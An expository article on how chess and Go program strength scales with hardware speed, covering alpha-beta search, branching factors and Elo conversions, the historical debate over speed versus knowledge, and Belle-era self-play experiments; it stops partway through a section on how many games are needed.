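# Computer chess and Go playing strength as a function of hardware speed

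## How faster hardware becomes stronger play

Chess and Go programs now play far better than any human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, in 2016. Because games have clear results and the same program can run on a slow computer or a fast one, researchers can give a program more computing power, change nothing else, and measure how much better it plays. This experiment is hard to run elsewhere in artificial intelligence research. Researchers have run it with game programs since the late 1970s, when Ken Thompson began matching copies of his chess machine Belle against each other.

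The measurements have since become evidence in a dispute over whether faster machines or better ideas drove progress in AI before deep learning. They are reported in different units, such as rating points per ply, per doubling of speed, or per tenfold increase in speed, and careless conversion can make consistent results seem to disagree or hide a real disagreement.

### The game tree

To choose a move, a classical engine generates every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each of those, and so on. This produces a game tree, with the current position as its root, positions as nodes and moves as branches. One move by one player is a ply, a term Arthur Samuel introduced in 1959, according to *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991). A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so the tree has about 35 positions one ply down and 1,225 two plies down. If W moves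 are available at each turn, the tree has W^D positions at depth D. At eight plies, or four moves by each side, that is about 2.25 trillion positions.

Searching to the end of the game is hopeless. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47, and works out that a computer spending one nanosecond on each would need some 3 × 10^30 years. (For Go the number is about 10^170.) The engine therefore stops at some depth and guesses. The guess comes from an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking any further ahead. In the classical design it is a weighted sum,

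h = c1·f1 + c2·f2 + … + cn·fn,

where the f's are features such as material, mobility and king safety, and the c's are their weights. Material dominates. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the usual values in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn: 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook, 850 to 1,000 for a queen.

Minimax is the rule for carrying those guesses back up to the root. In Plaat's example tree, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions from White's point of view.

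| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

Moves A and C each lead to a 6 only if Black blunders. Black picks the minimum in each row and White picks the maximum of those minima, so White plays B and the position is worth 2. A deeper tree works the same way, with minimum and maximum alternating all the way up.

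Deeper search should help mainly because the evaluation function does not account for what is about to happen. A position where White's queen has just taken a pawn scores well for White even if Black can take the queen next move, and searching one more ply exposes the mistake. For the same reason, engines also follow captures and checks past their nominal depth until the position is quiet. But deeper search is not guaranteed to help. Repeatedly taking maxima and minima of noisy scores can amplify the noise, and Nau, Pearl and others have studied trees in which deeper search gives worse answers. Plaat reports that this seldom happens in practice. So from the start, people had to play many games to measure the value of an extra ply in chess.

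### Alpha-beta search

Plain minimax searches many positions that cannot change its answer. Suppose the engine has finished searching move B in the table and found that it guarantees White a score of 2. It turns to move C, and Black's first reply scores 1. The engine can skip the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to 1 or less after C, which is worse for White than B. This is called a cutoff. Alpha-beta search is minimax with every such cutoff taken, and it gives the same answer as minimax. The name comes from the two numbers that the program carries down the tree: alpha, the score White has already secured, and beta, the corresponding limit for Black.

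The number of positions alpha-beta skips depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If it follows the rows of the table as printed, it evaluates seven of the nine positions. If it starts with B and always tries Black's best reply first, it evaluates five. In the worst order, it evaluates all nine.

Five is the minimum for this tree, and the reason generalises. To prove that a position is worth exactly 2, an engine has to show that White can get at least 2, and also that White can't get more. For "at least 2", one good move for White at each turn is enough, but the engine must check every reply by Black. For "no more than 2" it must check every move by White, with one good reply by Black to each. In either proof the tree widens only on every second ply, so the number of final positions grows like W^(D/2), the square root of W^D. Marsland credits Knuth and Moore (1975) with the most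 elegant proof of the exact count for a uniform tree:

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For the little tree that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess at eight plies it is about 3 million positions in place of 2.25 trillion. At a million positions a second, this is the difference between three seconds and 26 days. Put the other way round, a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search reaches about twice the depth of minimax in the same time.

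An engine has to search to find the best move, but it can use shallower searches to predict which move to try first. It searches to depth 1, then depth 2, then depth 3 (iterative deepening), and stores its results in a large cache, the transposition table, so that each round tries the previous round's best moves first. The early rounds take very little time compared with the last one. Plaat says that in strong programs the first move tried is the best at more than 90% of nodes, so real engines run fairly near the ideal of always trying the best move first.

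### What one more ply costs

The effective branching factor determines how much deeper an engine can search on faster hardware. It is the factor by which the work grows when the search goes one ply deeper. For minimax in chess it is about 35. For well-ordered alpha-beta it is about the square root of that, and Regan puts it at about 6 from cutoffs alone. An engine with a factor of 6 needs a machine six times as fast to search one ply deeper in the same time.

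Later engines got the branching factor much lower by giving up the guarantee of matching minimax. Much of the drop came from two techniques. With late move reductions, the engine searches only the first few moves on its ranked list to full depth and the rest several plies shallower. If it effectively searches fewer than four moves per position to full depth, Regan's arithmetic gives a branching factor below the square root of four, or two. With the null move, the engine lets one side pass, so that the opponent moves twice in a row. If the passing side still stands well enough to cause a cutoff, the engine drops the branch without a full search. This goes wrong in the rare positions where a player would benefit from passing, most of them endgames. The Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for engine programmers, puts the branching factor below three for programs that use such methods and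 near or below two for strong ones.

With pruning, "depth" no longer means what it meant for minimax. A full-width search to depth 9 finds every checkmate in five moves. Stockfish, one of the strongest open-source engines, can miss short mates until it reaches much higher nominal depths because it discards more than 90% of the moves, according to the project's FAQ.

The branching factor also depends on how it is calculated. The Stockfish team computes it as the D-th root of the total node count at depth D. On the developers' page *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 takes about 423 million nodes to reach depth 50 from the starting position, which gives a branching factor of 1.49. But this average includes the early plies, where the node count grew faster. Between depth 20 and depth 40, the same engine's count rises from 631,058 to 41,399,955, a factor of only 1.23 per ply. This second kind of figure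 is the better guide to how many more nodes the next ply will take. Both figures come from a single search of a single position, so their decimals are not very reliable. Small differences in the branching factor also compound over many plies. Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49, although the average factors are only 1.68 and 1.49. This ratio doesn't measure how much better Stockfish 17 plays, because the two engines search differently at the same nominal depth.

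### Rating points

Strength needs a scale of its own, and nearly everyone uses the one that Arpad Elo designed for human chess. It rests on one assumption, that the difference d between two ratings predicts the share of the points the higher-rated player will score, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger player |
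|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

To estimate a rating difference d, experimenters play a match and invert the formula, which gives d = 400·log10(s/(1−s)) for a score of s. In one Stockfish test, a copy running on eight processor threads played 1,000 games against a copy running on one, winning 476, drawing 521 and losing 3. Its score was 73.65%, which corresponds to a 179-point advantage.

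Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating needs an anchor in some pool of players. On the international chess federation's scale, 2200 is roughly master level and 2500 is a requirement for the grandmaster title. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in May 2014. Engines have ratings far above 3000, but they earn them mostly by playing one another, and how well those ratings predict results against humans is a separate problem.

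Under the Elo formula, the ratio of points won to points lost is 10^(d/400), where d is the rating difference. If every doubling of computing power adds the same number of rating points, that ratio grows as a fixed power of the speed advantage. At 70 rating points per doubling, the exponent is about 0.58, so a program running at a hundred times the speed of an identical copy should win about 14 or 15 points for each one it loses. Adding up rating gains over many doublings assumes that Elo's curve still holds at large differences, which it may not.

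### Converting between plies, doublings and factors of ten

Early experimenters fixed the search depth and reported points per ply. Later ones mostly varied time or speed and reported points per doubling. Historians of hardware tend to think in factors of ten. With an effective branching factor b, one ply costs log2(b) doublings, so

gain per doubling = gain per ply / log2(b).

A factor of ten is log2(10), or 3.32, doublings whatever the program.

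An engine with a branching factor of 5.5 needs 2.46 doublings of speed to search one ply deeper, so a gain of 250 rating points per ply is about 100 per doubling. At the same branching factor, Thompson's first result for Belle, about 200 points per ply, would be 81 per doubling. With a branching factor of 2, each doubling adds one ply, so the gains per ply and per doubling are the same. A tenfold increase in speed is 3.32 doublings, so a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase is about 73 per doubling.

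The next table holds the value of a doubling constant and lets only the branching factor change.

| Branching factor | Doublings per ply | Points per ply, at 70 per doubling | Points per ply, at 100 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.58 | 181 | 258 |
| 5.5 | 2.46 | 172 | 246 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 111 | 158 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 70 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 41 | 58 |

Down each column, the value of a ply falls by more than three quarters while the value of a doubling in hardware speed stays the same. So if a 1980s program gained 180 points from a ply and a modern one gains 40, that alone is not evidence of diminishing returns, because each extra ply may now take less computation. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strong Go programs since 2006, grows its tree unevenly and has no fixed depth to count, so its gains can be measured per doubling but not per ply.

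Engine programmers have long used a rule of thumb of 50 to 70 Elo points per doubling of speed. A contributor to the forum thread *Elo versus speed* believed that it came from David Levy and Monty Newborn's book *How Computers Play Chess* (1991), but did not know what data it was based on. The gain depends on how much time the engines already have, so any such figure is incomplete without its time control. For small speedups, *Useful data* gives 2.10 points per 1% of extra speed when each side has ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move, and 1.43 points when each has six times as long. Scaled up to a doubling, these come to about 146 and 100 points.

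### Four ways to count computing power

"Twice the computing power" can mean double the thinking time, nodes (positions) per second, arithmetic operations per second, or number of processors. Only the first two are nearly interchangeable.

For a fixed program, doubling the time and doubling the speed of the machine both let it visit twice as many positions. But a longer search also fills the transposition table, so a test that doubles the time without enlarging the table will slightly underestimate the benefit of the extra time. In games of a minute a side, Stockfish lost 48 points when its developers cut its table from 64 megabytes to one. In games four times as long, it lost 95 points when they cut the table from 256 megabytes to one.

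Nodes per second is a good measure within one program and a poor one between programs, since an engine can always visit more positions by thinking less about each. Within one program it allows a very clean test. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small neural network, and it saves time by updating part of the network's calculation from one position to the next instead of starting afresh. When the developers switched this shortcut off, the speed fell from 1.29 million nodes per second to 0.70 million, and the engine lost 68 points, give or take 10. That is 0.89 of a halving, so about 76 points per doubling. (The test used openings that favour one side, which cuts down on draws and widens rating gaps.)

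Operations per second measures the machine, not the program, which makes it the natural unit for comparing computers decades apart. The number of positions an engine can search with those operations also depends on the program. Since the late 1950s, programmers had discussed representing a chessboard as strings of 64 bits, one bit per square. This representation brought a large gain in speed when processors that handle 64 bits at a time arrived. Regan shows, for example, how to update a rook's available moves along a rank in two machine cycles. The gain arguably came from both the hardware and the idea, and a count of nodes per second can't separate their contributions.

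Doubling the number of processors is the least effective of the four. Alpha-beta saves work by using the value of the first move as a bound when it searches the second. A second processor that starts on the second move immediately lacks that bound, so it will search positions that a lone processor would have skipped. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Parallel Search* page therefore distinguishes scaling, the increase in nodes per second, from speedup, the reduction in the time needed to reach a given depth. It also gives two theoretical results from Raphael Finkel and John Fishburn. Their simpler way of dividing the tree among p processors yields a speedup of p^0.5, or only 4 for 16 processors. Putting all the processors on the first move before dividing the other moves among them yields p^0.8, or about 9.

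The best-known measurements come from Hyatt, one of the programmers of Cray Blitz, a chess program that ran on Cray supercomputers. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Dynamic Tree Splitting* page reproduces his results for 24 positions from a single game. His method ran 2.0 times as fast on two processors as on one, 3.7 times as fast on four, 6.6 on eight and 11.1 on sixteen. Two older methods were 4.6 and 6.0 times as fast on sixteen.

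The amount of wasted work differed between positions. In one, sixteen processors visited 416 million nodes where one processor had needed 155 million, so they finished only six times sooner despite visiting nodes sixteen times as fast. In another, they did about 5% extra work and finished 15.3 times sooner. These figures need some caution, because Vincent Diepeveen, another chess programmer, attacked them in 2002 and they are oddly neat. In many positions, the two-processor time is half the one-processor time to the second.

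Stockfish's developers have measured how much playing strength extra threads add. The threads all search the same tree from the root and share results through the transposition table. In games with one minute per side, eight threads gained 179 rating points over one thread, while one thread given eight times as long gained 218. The developers call this 82% efficiency, the ratio of the two rating gains. Efficiency in terms of speed is lower. Eight times as long is three doublings, and if each doubling is worth the same number of points, 179 points correspond to about 2.5 doublings. Eight threads therefore did the work of a single processor roughly 5.5 times as fast, which is about 69% efficiency.

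The loss is slight with only two threads. A member of a computer chess forum found that an engine using two threads was 6 ± 5 points weaker than with double the time, where doubling the time was worth about 90 points. In the forum thread *Stockfish 8*, Laskos calculated from this that the second thread made the engine about 1.91 times as fast. Another poster recalled that the usual figure for doubling the processor cores had been 1.7 a few years earlier.

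The losses also shrink as searches get longer. In later tests on *Useful data*, played as very fast games, 64 threads needed about twice as many nodes as one thread to play equally well, so the engine lost the benefit of one of the six doublings from 1 to 64 threads. The developers estimate that in the long games of engine championships, efficiency could reach 80% or more even with over 300 threads, if nodes per second rises in proportion to the number of threads. They call this extrapolation a leap of faith.

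## Three views of what held game programs back

The two main inputs to a game program are the speed of its machine and the ideas in its code, which include search methods and knowledge of the game. The binding constraint is the input that would have raised performance most if it had been increased while the others stayed fixed. Ideas have no unit of measurement, so nobody can compare doubling the speed with doubling the ideas. The practical alternative is to compare improvements that actually happened, such as ten years of faster machines and ten years of better programs.

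If speed was the binding constraint, three things should be true:

- More hardware alone would have helped much. A program from 1980, with its code unchanged, should play far better on a machine from 1990.
- Better ideas alone would have helped little. On a machine from 1980, a program from 1990 should play only slightly better than one from 1980.
- Programmers already knew the methods that finally won, or found them quickly once the hardware existed.

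The history of the methods matters because a fast machine may be of little use until somebody thinks of a way to use it. If that takes twenty years, the missing idea caused the delay. Chess seems to support the view that hardware speed was the limit. Prost (2012) points out in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* that by the early 1950s the mathematician Norbert Wiener had proposed combining minimax, a fixed search depth and an evaluation function, and that the principles have not fundamentally changed since.

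### Speed

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the broadest case for speed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He starts from the idea that each task needs a certain amount of computing. In robot vision, by his account, a machine running at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) can follow a white line, one running at 10 MIPS can follow a complex patch of grey, and one running at 100 MIPS can follow a road.

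Moravec claims that general computer power grew a hundred-thousand-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. Budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, so as prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A laboratory paid a few million dollars for 1 MIPS in the 1960s and $10,000 by the mid-1980s. Moravec calls this stagnation the big freeze, and he thinks it explains why AI seemed to stand still for thirty years.

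The freeze did not affect chess, because a winning program was good advertising. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored computer chess, and chess programs ran on supercomputers or on special machines of comparable power. They also kept improving while most of AI did not. In Moravec's view, AI advanced where it had fast machines. But he also says that the prestige of chess attracted talented programmers and machine designers. Chess therefore had both more talent and faster machines than the rest of AI, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

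Moravec's plot of chess ratings runs from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. In the caption, he credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scoring, "and especially a ten-million-fold increase" in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. Ten million is about 23 doublings. If the extra search had produced the whole rise, each doubling would have added about 82 points, which is close to the 81 that Thompson's first result for Belle implies. But the early ratings are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found no transparent sources for them, and people commonly put them anywhere from 800 to 1200. Starting from 1200 would lower the figure to about 65 points per doubling.

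Some of the ten-million-fold increase also came from clever design. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rates Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS. Its general-purpose computing power was about a thousand MIPS. The remaining factor of 3,000 came from 256 chips wired specially for chess and modeled on Belle. As with 64-bit boards, the gain required both hardware and an idea, in this case how to build a move generator as a circuit.

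Moravec also compares Deep Blue with his estimate of human brainpower. Scaling up from the retina, he puts the brain at 100 million MIPS, about thirty times Deep Blue, and suggests that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at 1/30 efficiency. He has no independent evidence for the 1/30, so the agreement between the two numbers is weak support for his estimate.

Prost argues that ratings should rise in a straight line as hardware improves. Machines get faster exponentially and the game tree grows exponentially with depth, so the depth a program can reach rises linearly, and so should its rating if each ply is worth 200 points, as Thompson found. If speed doubles every two years and the branching factor is 5.5, a program gains a ply about every five years, or some 41 points a year. The ratings Prost cites rose from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011, or about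 37 points a year. The fit is surprisingly good, but it doesn't show that hardware alone produced the gains. A steady supply of new ideas would also produce a straight line, and better pruning brought the branching factor well below 5.5 over those years.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and reward), drew advice for researchers from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but a typical research project is too short to benefit. Over those few years computing power looks fixed, and building in human knowledge looks like one of the only ways to improve a program. So researchers build it in, and it helps at first. Later the gains level off, the built-in knowledge gets in the way, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search or learning instead.

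By Sutton's account, most chess researchers had pursued methods that used human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when massive, deep search beat Kasparov. He writes that Go programmers' enormous efforts to avoid search likewise proved "irrelevant, or worse" twenty years later, once programs applied search effectively at scale.

Sutton values ideas such as search and learning by self-play because they keep improving as computation grows. He also concedes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", though researchers who spend time on one have less for the other. What his account of Go shows about the binding constraint depends heavily on the word "effectively". If effective search in Go required an invention as well as faster machines, then a missing idea held Go programs back, even if the invention later scaled well.

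Experience in chess supports parts of this. Marsland regards Belle's 1980 play-off win over Chaos, a program that searched selectively, as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search makes up for missing knowledge. Marsland and Björnsson note that more speed dramatically improves even the simplest chess programs. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) reports a conference panel in which Feng-hsiung Hsu described his experience with Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue. Capable chess experts had revised its evaluation function several times without improving it much, and had occasionally made it worse. Hsu preferred to let experts name the important features, such as isolated pawns, and to set the weights mostly by statistics from databases of good games.

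### Knowledge and algorithms

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, supplied most of the chess knowledge in the evaluation function of Hitech, a machine built at Carnegie Mellon. In a newsgroup post, *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall* (1990), he reported that Hitech's US rating had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413, with no increase in the speed of its hardware. The improvement, he said, came mainly from teaching it patterns for important chess situations. In the Aegon tournament it scored 5 out of 6 against strong human players, and beat David Bronstein, who had once drawn a match for the world championship. The next best computer scored 3. (Six games is not many.)

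In work with colleagues that year, Berliner made the general claim that small increases in search depth cannot close a gap in chess knowledge. For example, a weak pawn structure may not hurt a player for thirty plies. Extending a program's search from eight plies to ten would not reveal the damage, but an evaluation function that detects the weakness takes it into account at once.

Hsu replied to Berliner's post that a rating of 2413 was roughly what one would expect from Hitech's speed alone, and that Deep Thought might be no better at the same speed. This explains Hitech's level in 1990 but not its improvement since 1985, when the same hardware played 263 points worse. Some of that improvement may have come from fixing bugs in a new program rather than from adding chess knowledge.

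Berliner answered by comparing Hitech with commercial chess computers, which ran at a tenth of its speed or less. Speed alone would have put their ratings around 2100, and they were doing better than that. Hsu agreed that they had "something extra" that both Hitech and Deep Thought lacked. He still believed that speed alone was enough, though he did not think it should be the only emphasis. But he estimated that the top commercial programs were about 300 points ahead of the top academic ones at equal speed, assuming that the academic machines lost 200 points for each sixfold cut in speed. At that rate, 300 points equals a nearly 15-fold increase in speed, or about six years of hardware progress if speed doubles every 18 months. Hitech's own gain of 263 points is equivalent to about a tenfold increase. Although Hsu was the most prominent advocate of speed, his estimate is evidence that better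 ideas alone would have helped a good deal.

Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on the checkers program Chinook, was more pessimistic about speed. Chinook lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley in 1992, winning two games to Tinsley's four. *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993) concluded that the brute-force techniques of the day could not by themselves beat human champions in games as complex as checkers. On the 1991 panel, Schaeffer had said that it was still very easy to set up a chess position that would baffle a program even at 1,000 times the speed. He expected conventional methods to fall short of the world champion for a long time, but Deep Blue won in 1997. He may well have been right about the baffling positions, because a program can win a match without understanding every position that somebody could construct.

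In the paper by Levinson and colleagues, Schaeffer describes researchers' incentives in nearly the opposite way from Sutton. He complained that because faster programs reliably played better, programmers chose short projects, such as making a move generator 10% faster, and neglected long ones, such as programs that learn. In Sutton's account, the quick reward comes from adding knowledge. Both wanted more work on learning. But Schaeffer's complaint also implies that more hardware would have helped, since programmers would be tempted to work on speed only if it improved play.

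Human players are the best reason to think that knowledge could have been worth a great deal. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) compares Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second with about two for a person. Whatever Kasparov had in place of speed made up for that hundred-million-fold difference, though this doesn't show that anyone in 1990 knew how to put it into a program.

Go was the strongest case for the knowledge view. In 2001 the best Go programs were still far weaker than the best humans, and one obvious explanation was that the game tree of Go is much larger than that of chess. Bouzy and Cazenave tested this explanation in *Computer Go* (2001) by looking at other games, including small-board Go and go-moku, in which the aim is to get five pieces in a row. The sizes below are rough estimates, and the estimate for chess positions is higher than Plaat's.

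| Game | Possible positions | Nodes in the smallest tree that solves the game | Programs in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-moku, 15×15 | 10^100 | 10^80 | Game solved |
| Go, 9×9 | 10^40 | 10^85 | Far below the best humans |
| Chess | 10^50 | 10^123 | At least level with the best human |
| Go, 19×19 | 10^160 | 10^400 | Far below the best humans |

Bouzy and Cazenave argued that the main obstacle for Go programs was evaluation. If board size were the obstacle, 9×9 Go should have been easier than chess, and they rejected the reply that too few people had worked on the small board. A chess program can roughly judge who is ahead by counting material, but Go has no equally quick count. They advised Go programmers to reverse the chess design by concentrating on the evaluation function and move generation, and using tree search only to check the results. The history *A graphical representation of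 the increasing strength of computer Go programs* fits their diagnosis. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors had little effect on the strength of Go programs, while chess programs could use them to search deeper.

One program in the same survey is evidence against the view that Go needed more knowledge. Brügmann's *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) described Gobble, which played random games to the end and judged each move by the average result. Its only knowledge of Go was a rule against filling in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. With a handicap of a few stones, it was competitive on a 9×9 board with Many Faces of Go, a much more complex program. The error in its averages shrank with the square root of the number of games, and Bouzy and Cazenave calculate that judging a move to within one point would take about 10,000 games. One version of Gobble played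 500 to 1,000, so a faster machine could have made its averages more accurate. Whether this counts as a method that programmers "already knew" depends on how much Gobble still lacked.

### Speed and ideas as complements

In much of this argument, speed and knowledge are substitutes. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) explain in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* that perfect knowledge would make search unnecessary, exhaustive search would make knowledge unnecessary, and real programs fall somewhere in between, trading one for the other. But two inputs can also be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

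In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano divides progress in chess engines into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers design an engine for the machines and the level of play of their own day. When a later engine is tested on a modern machine, its measured gain over an older one may therefore include both a real improvement and a better fit to the hardware.

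To separate them, Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on hardware from its own period, and the experimenter measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much the old engine needs to catch up. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine can win with 1% of the old hardware, but the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware. The new software is then worth a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one, and the extra factor of 100 is adaptation.

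Complementary inputs also make it impossible to divide the credit in only one way. Here are some invented ratings:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 2700 |
| New program | 2600 | 3300 |

The total gain is 900 points. The machine alone adds 300, the program alone adds 200, and the remaining 400 appear only when both change. The table doesn't show how to divide those 400 points between hardware and software, so hardware's share depends on which change is made first. It is 300 points, or a third of the total, if the machine changes first, and 700 points, or more than three quarters, if the program does.

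Several real cases look like this. Marsland describes how the chess program Blitz originally saved time by discarding some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. Running on a Cray supercomputer, its successor, Cray Blitz, was fast enough to stop discarding moves this way and still use much of its computationally demanding chess knowledge. Robert Levinson, who chaired the 1991 panel, blamed the poor showing of knowledge-based chess programs on the computation needed to apply their knowledge. Even in Moravec's account, which gives speed the most credit, the best method depends on the machine. He says that hand-crafted programs work best at 1 MIPS, while at 100 MIPS there are so many parameters to set that learning programs set them better than programmers can.

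A commenter on Christiano's post gave a more extreme example from Go. KataGo, a neural-network engine, reached a rating of about 2300 on an online server using a single processor core and only one playout per move. Older engines could not reach that rating even on large computing clusters. The commenter credited hardware rather than new ideas, because the underlying algorithms were old and new hardware had made it practical to train the network. The idea of a neural network would not have helped much on machines too slow to train one.

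Hardware and software almost certainly interact to some extent, so the complements view is fairly uninformative until somebody measures how much. The interaction could also go the other way. In the 1990 newsgroup thread, the mathematician Noam Elkies asked how strong the commercial chess programs would be at a thousand times the academics' speed. He presumed that their lead would be rather less than 300 points, since the full lead would put them at around 3000. If he was right, speed makes that kind of knowledge less valuable, and the two are substitutes rather than complements.

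### Where the views part

The case for speed depends on ratings continuing to rise through many doublings of hardware speed. Berliner's position suggests that searching deeper will eventually stop finding anything new unless programs also gain knowledge. Junghanns and Schaeffer go further, calling the published linear gains with depth in chess misleading and attributing them more to chess and chess programs than to search in general.

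People also disagree about what a rating gain means. Commenters on Christiano's post warned that matches between versions of the same engine overstate improvement. Many of the figures for both hardware and software gains come from such matches, so either could be exaggerated. Berliner preferred to cite results against human players.

How much of the gain in playing strength is credited to hardware and how much to software depends on which is counted first, unless the interaction between them is small. Running old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines could show how large that interaction is.

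Go is the hardest case for all three views. Sutton says it followed the same pattern as chess, twenty years later. Bouzy and Cazenave thought it needed a completely new model. On the complements view, faster machines and a suitable method each helped little in Go without the other. The dates matter, especially how long the method took to appear after machines were fast enough to use it.

Finally, games may be unusual among AI problems. Moravec and Sutton treat chess as part of a pattern that includes speech recognition and computer vision. But David Wilkins, another member of the 1991 panel, thought that brute force dominated chess because the game was small enough. A commenter on Christiano's post suspected a selection effect, with chess offering a long, smooth record of progress because nobody found the one breakthrough that would have ended it early.

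## Does strength keep rising as search deepens?

Everyone in computer chess expected the gains from deeper search to shrink eventually, since a program that already plays the best move can't improve by searching further, but they disagreed about when. Relying on faster hardware was a workable plan if the gains continued past the level of the world champion. If they ran out well below that level, faster machines alone could not have won, and Berliner was right that programs needed more knowledge.

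In 1978, James Gillogly and Monty Newborn independently made the first attempts to answer this question by comparing different programs. Newborn counted the positions each program searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, and related the counts to tournament results. He suggested that a brute-force program would gain 100 rating points each time its speed doubled. But his programs differed in much more than speed, so a fast program might have been strong for some other reason.

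### Belle against itself

Thompson got round this by making Belle play itself, with one side searching one ply deeper. In his first experiment he played 20 games between each pair of neighbouring depths from 3 to 8 plies, or 100 games in all. The 3-ply version scored only 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the 5-ply version. In its survey of early experiments, *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that a ply was worth 246 rating points on average.

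Thompson ran the second experiment with Joe Condon, who had built Belle with him. They matched every version from 4 to 9 plies against every other, again for 20 games a pair, or 300 games in all. Strength rose by an average of 217 points per ply. With a branching factor of 5.5, the first result comes to 100 points per doubling, the same as Newborn's rule, and the second to 88. People often round both results to 200 points per ply. The two experiments were published in 1982 and 1983, though Newborn later dated them to the late 1970s.

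Accounts differ on where Belle's gains began to slow, or whether they did. Condon and Thompson wrote that Newborn's rule held between 4 and 6 plies, but that ratings grew more slowly than it predicted beyond that. Newborn put the slowdown at ratings above 2000. Heinz sees no slowdown in the first experiment and a hint of one from 6 plies in the second, but it isn't statistically significant. Thompson said in a 2005 interview that the curve had to level off somewhere, but he couldn't tell where because Belle was still on the steep part.

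### More programs, much the same result

Over the next fifteen years other programmers repeated the experiment with their own programs. Some fixed the depth, as Thompson had, and others doubled the time or the speed.

| Published | Program | What varied | Games (per match) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | Depth, 3–8 plies | 100 (20) | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Belle | Depth, 4–9 plies | 300 (20) | 217 per ply |
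| 1988 | TechMate | Time | 6,882 (32 to 1,367) | 156 per doubling |
| 1990 | Hitech and Lotech | Depth, 4–9 plies | 1,056 (16) | 195 and 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | Number of processors | 450 (50) | 109 per doubling |
| 1996 | Phoenix | Depth, 3–9 plies | 120 (20) | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | Depth, 3–9 plies | 480 (80) | 200 per ply |

The Szabos ran their program TechMate on two linked Atari ST home computers. Its gains in strength seemed to shrink slightly at the longest thinking times, but those matches also had the fewest games. Mysliwietz roughly doubled the speed of the parallel program Zugzwang nine times by adding processors, and saw no decline in its gains.

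In the most ambitious comparison, Berliner's group played Hitech against Lotech, a version of Hitech whose evaluation function kept material, centrality and pawn structure but lost king safety and other specialised knowledge. Hyatt copied their results into a newsgroup thread, *Suggested chess experiment* (Arsenault, 1999). Hitech at 4 plies scored 8 out of 16 against Lotech at 5, so the extra knowledge was worth about one ply. At 6 plies, Hitech scored 9 out of 16 against Lotech at 8 and 6.5 against Lotech at 9, so the same knowledge was worth between two and three plies. This fits the complements view, in which knowledge gains value as search deepens, but different results in a couple of games would change the conclusion.

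In all the fixed-depth experiments, the deeper version scored between 70% and 80% against the version searching one ply less, with no clear downward trend by 9 plies. The Turk's scores even rose from 6 plies onwards. These results suggested that faster hardware would keep adding strength, which some researchers thought couldn't be true. Junghanns and colleagues, who ran the experiment with The Turk, argued in 1997 that diminishing returns existed but were hidden by the programs' many mistakes and the unusual length of self-play games. A long game presumably gives the shallower program more chances to go wrong, so even a small advantage in each move could decide it.

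### How many games are enough

There was a simpler explanation for the missing trend, which was that nobody had played enough games to see one. Ernst Heinz, who wrote the chess program DarkThought, worked this out in detail. (Mysliwietz had made the same complaint in 1994.) If a player scores a share w of the points in n games, the standard error of that share is approximately

s = √( w(1 − w) / n ),

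and the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one with 95% confidence.

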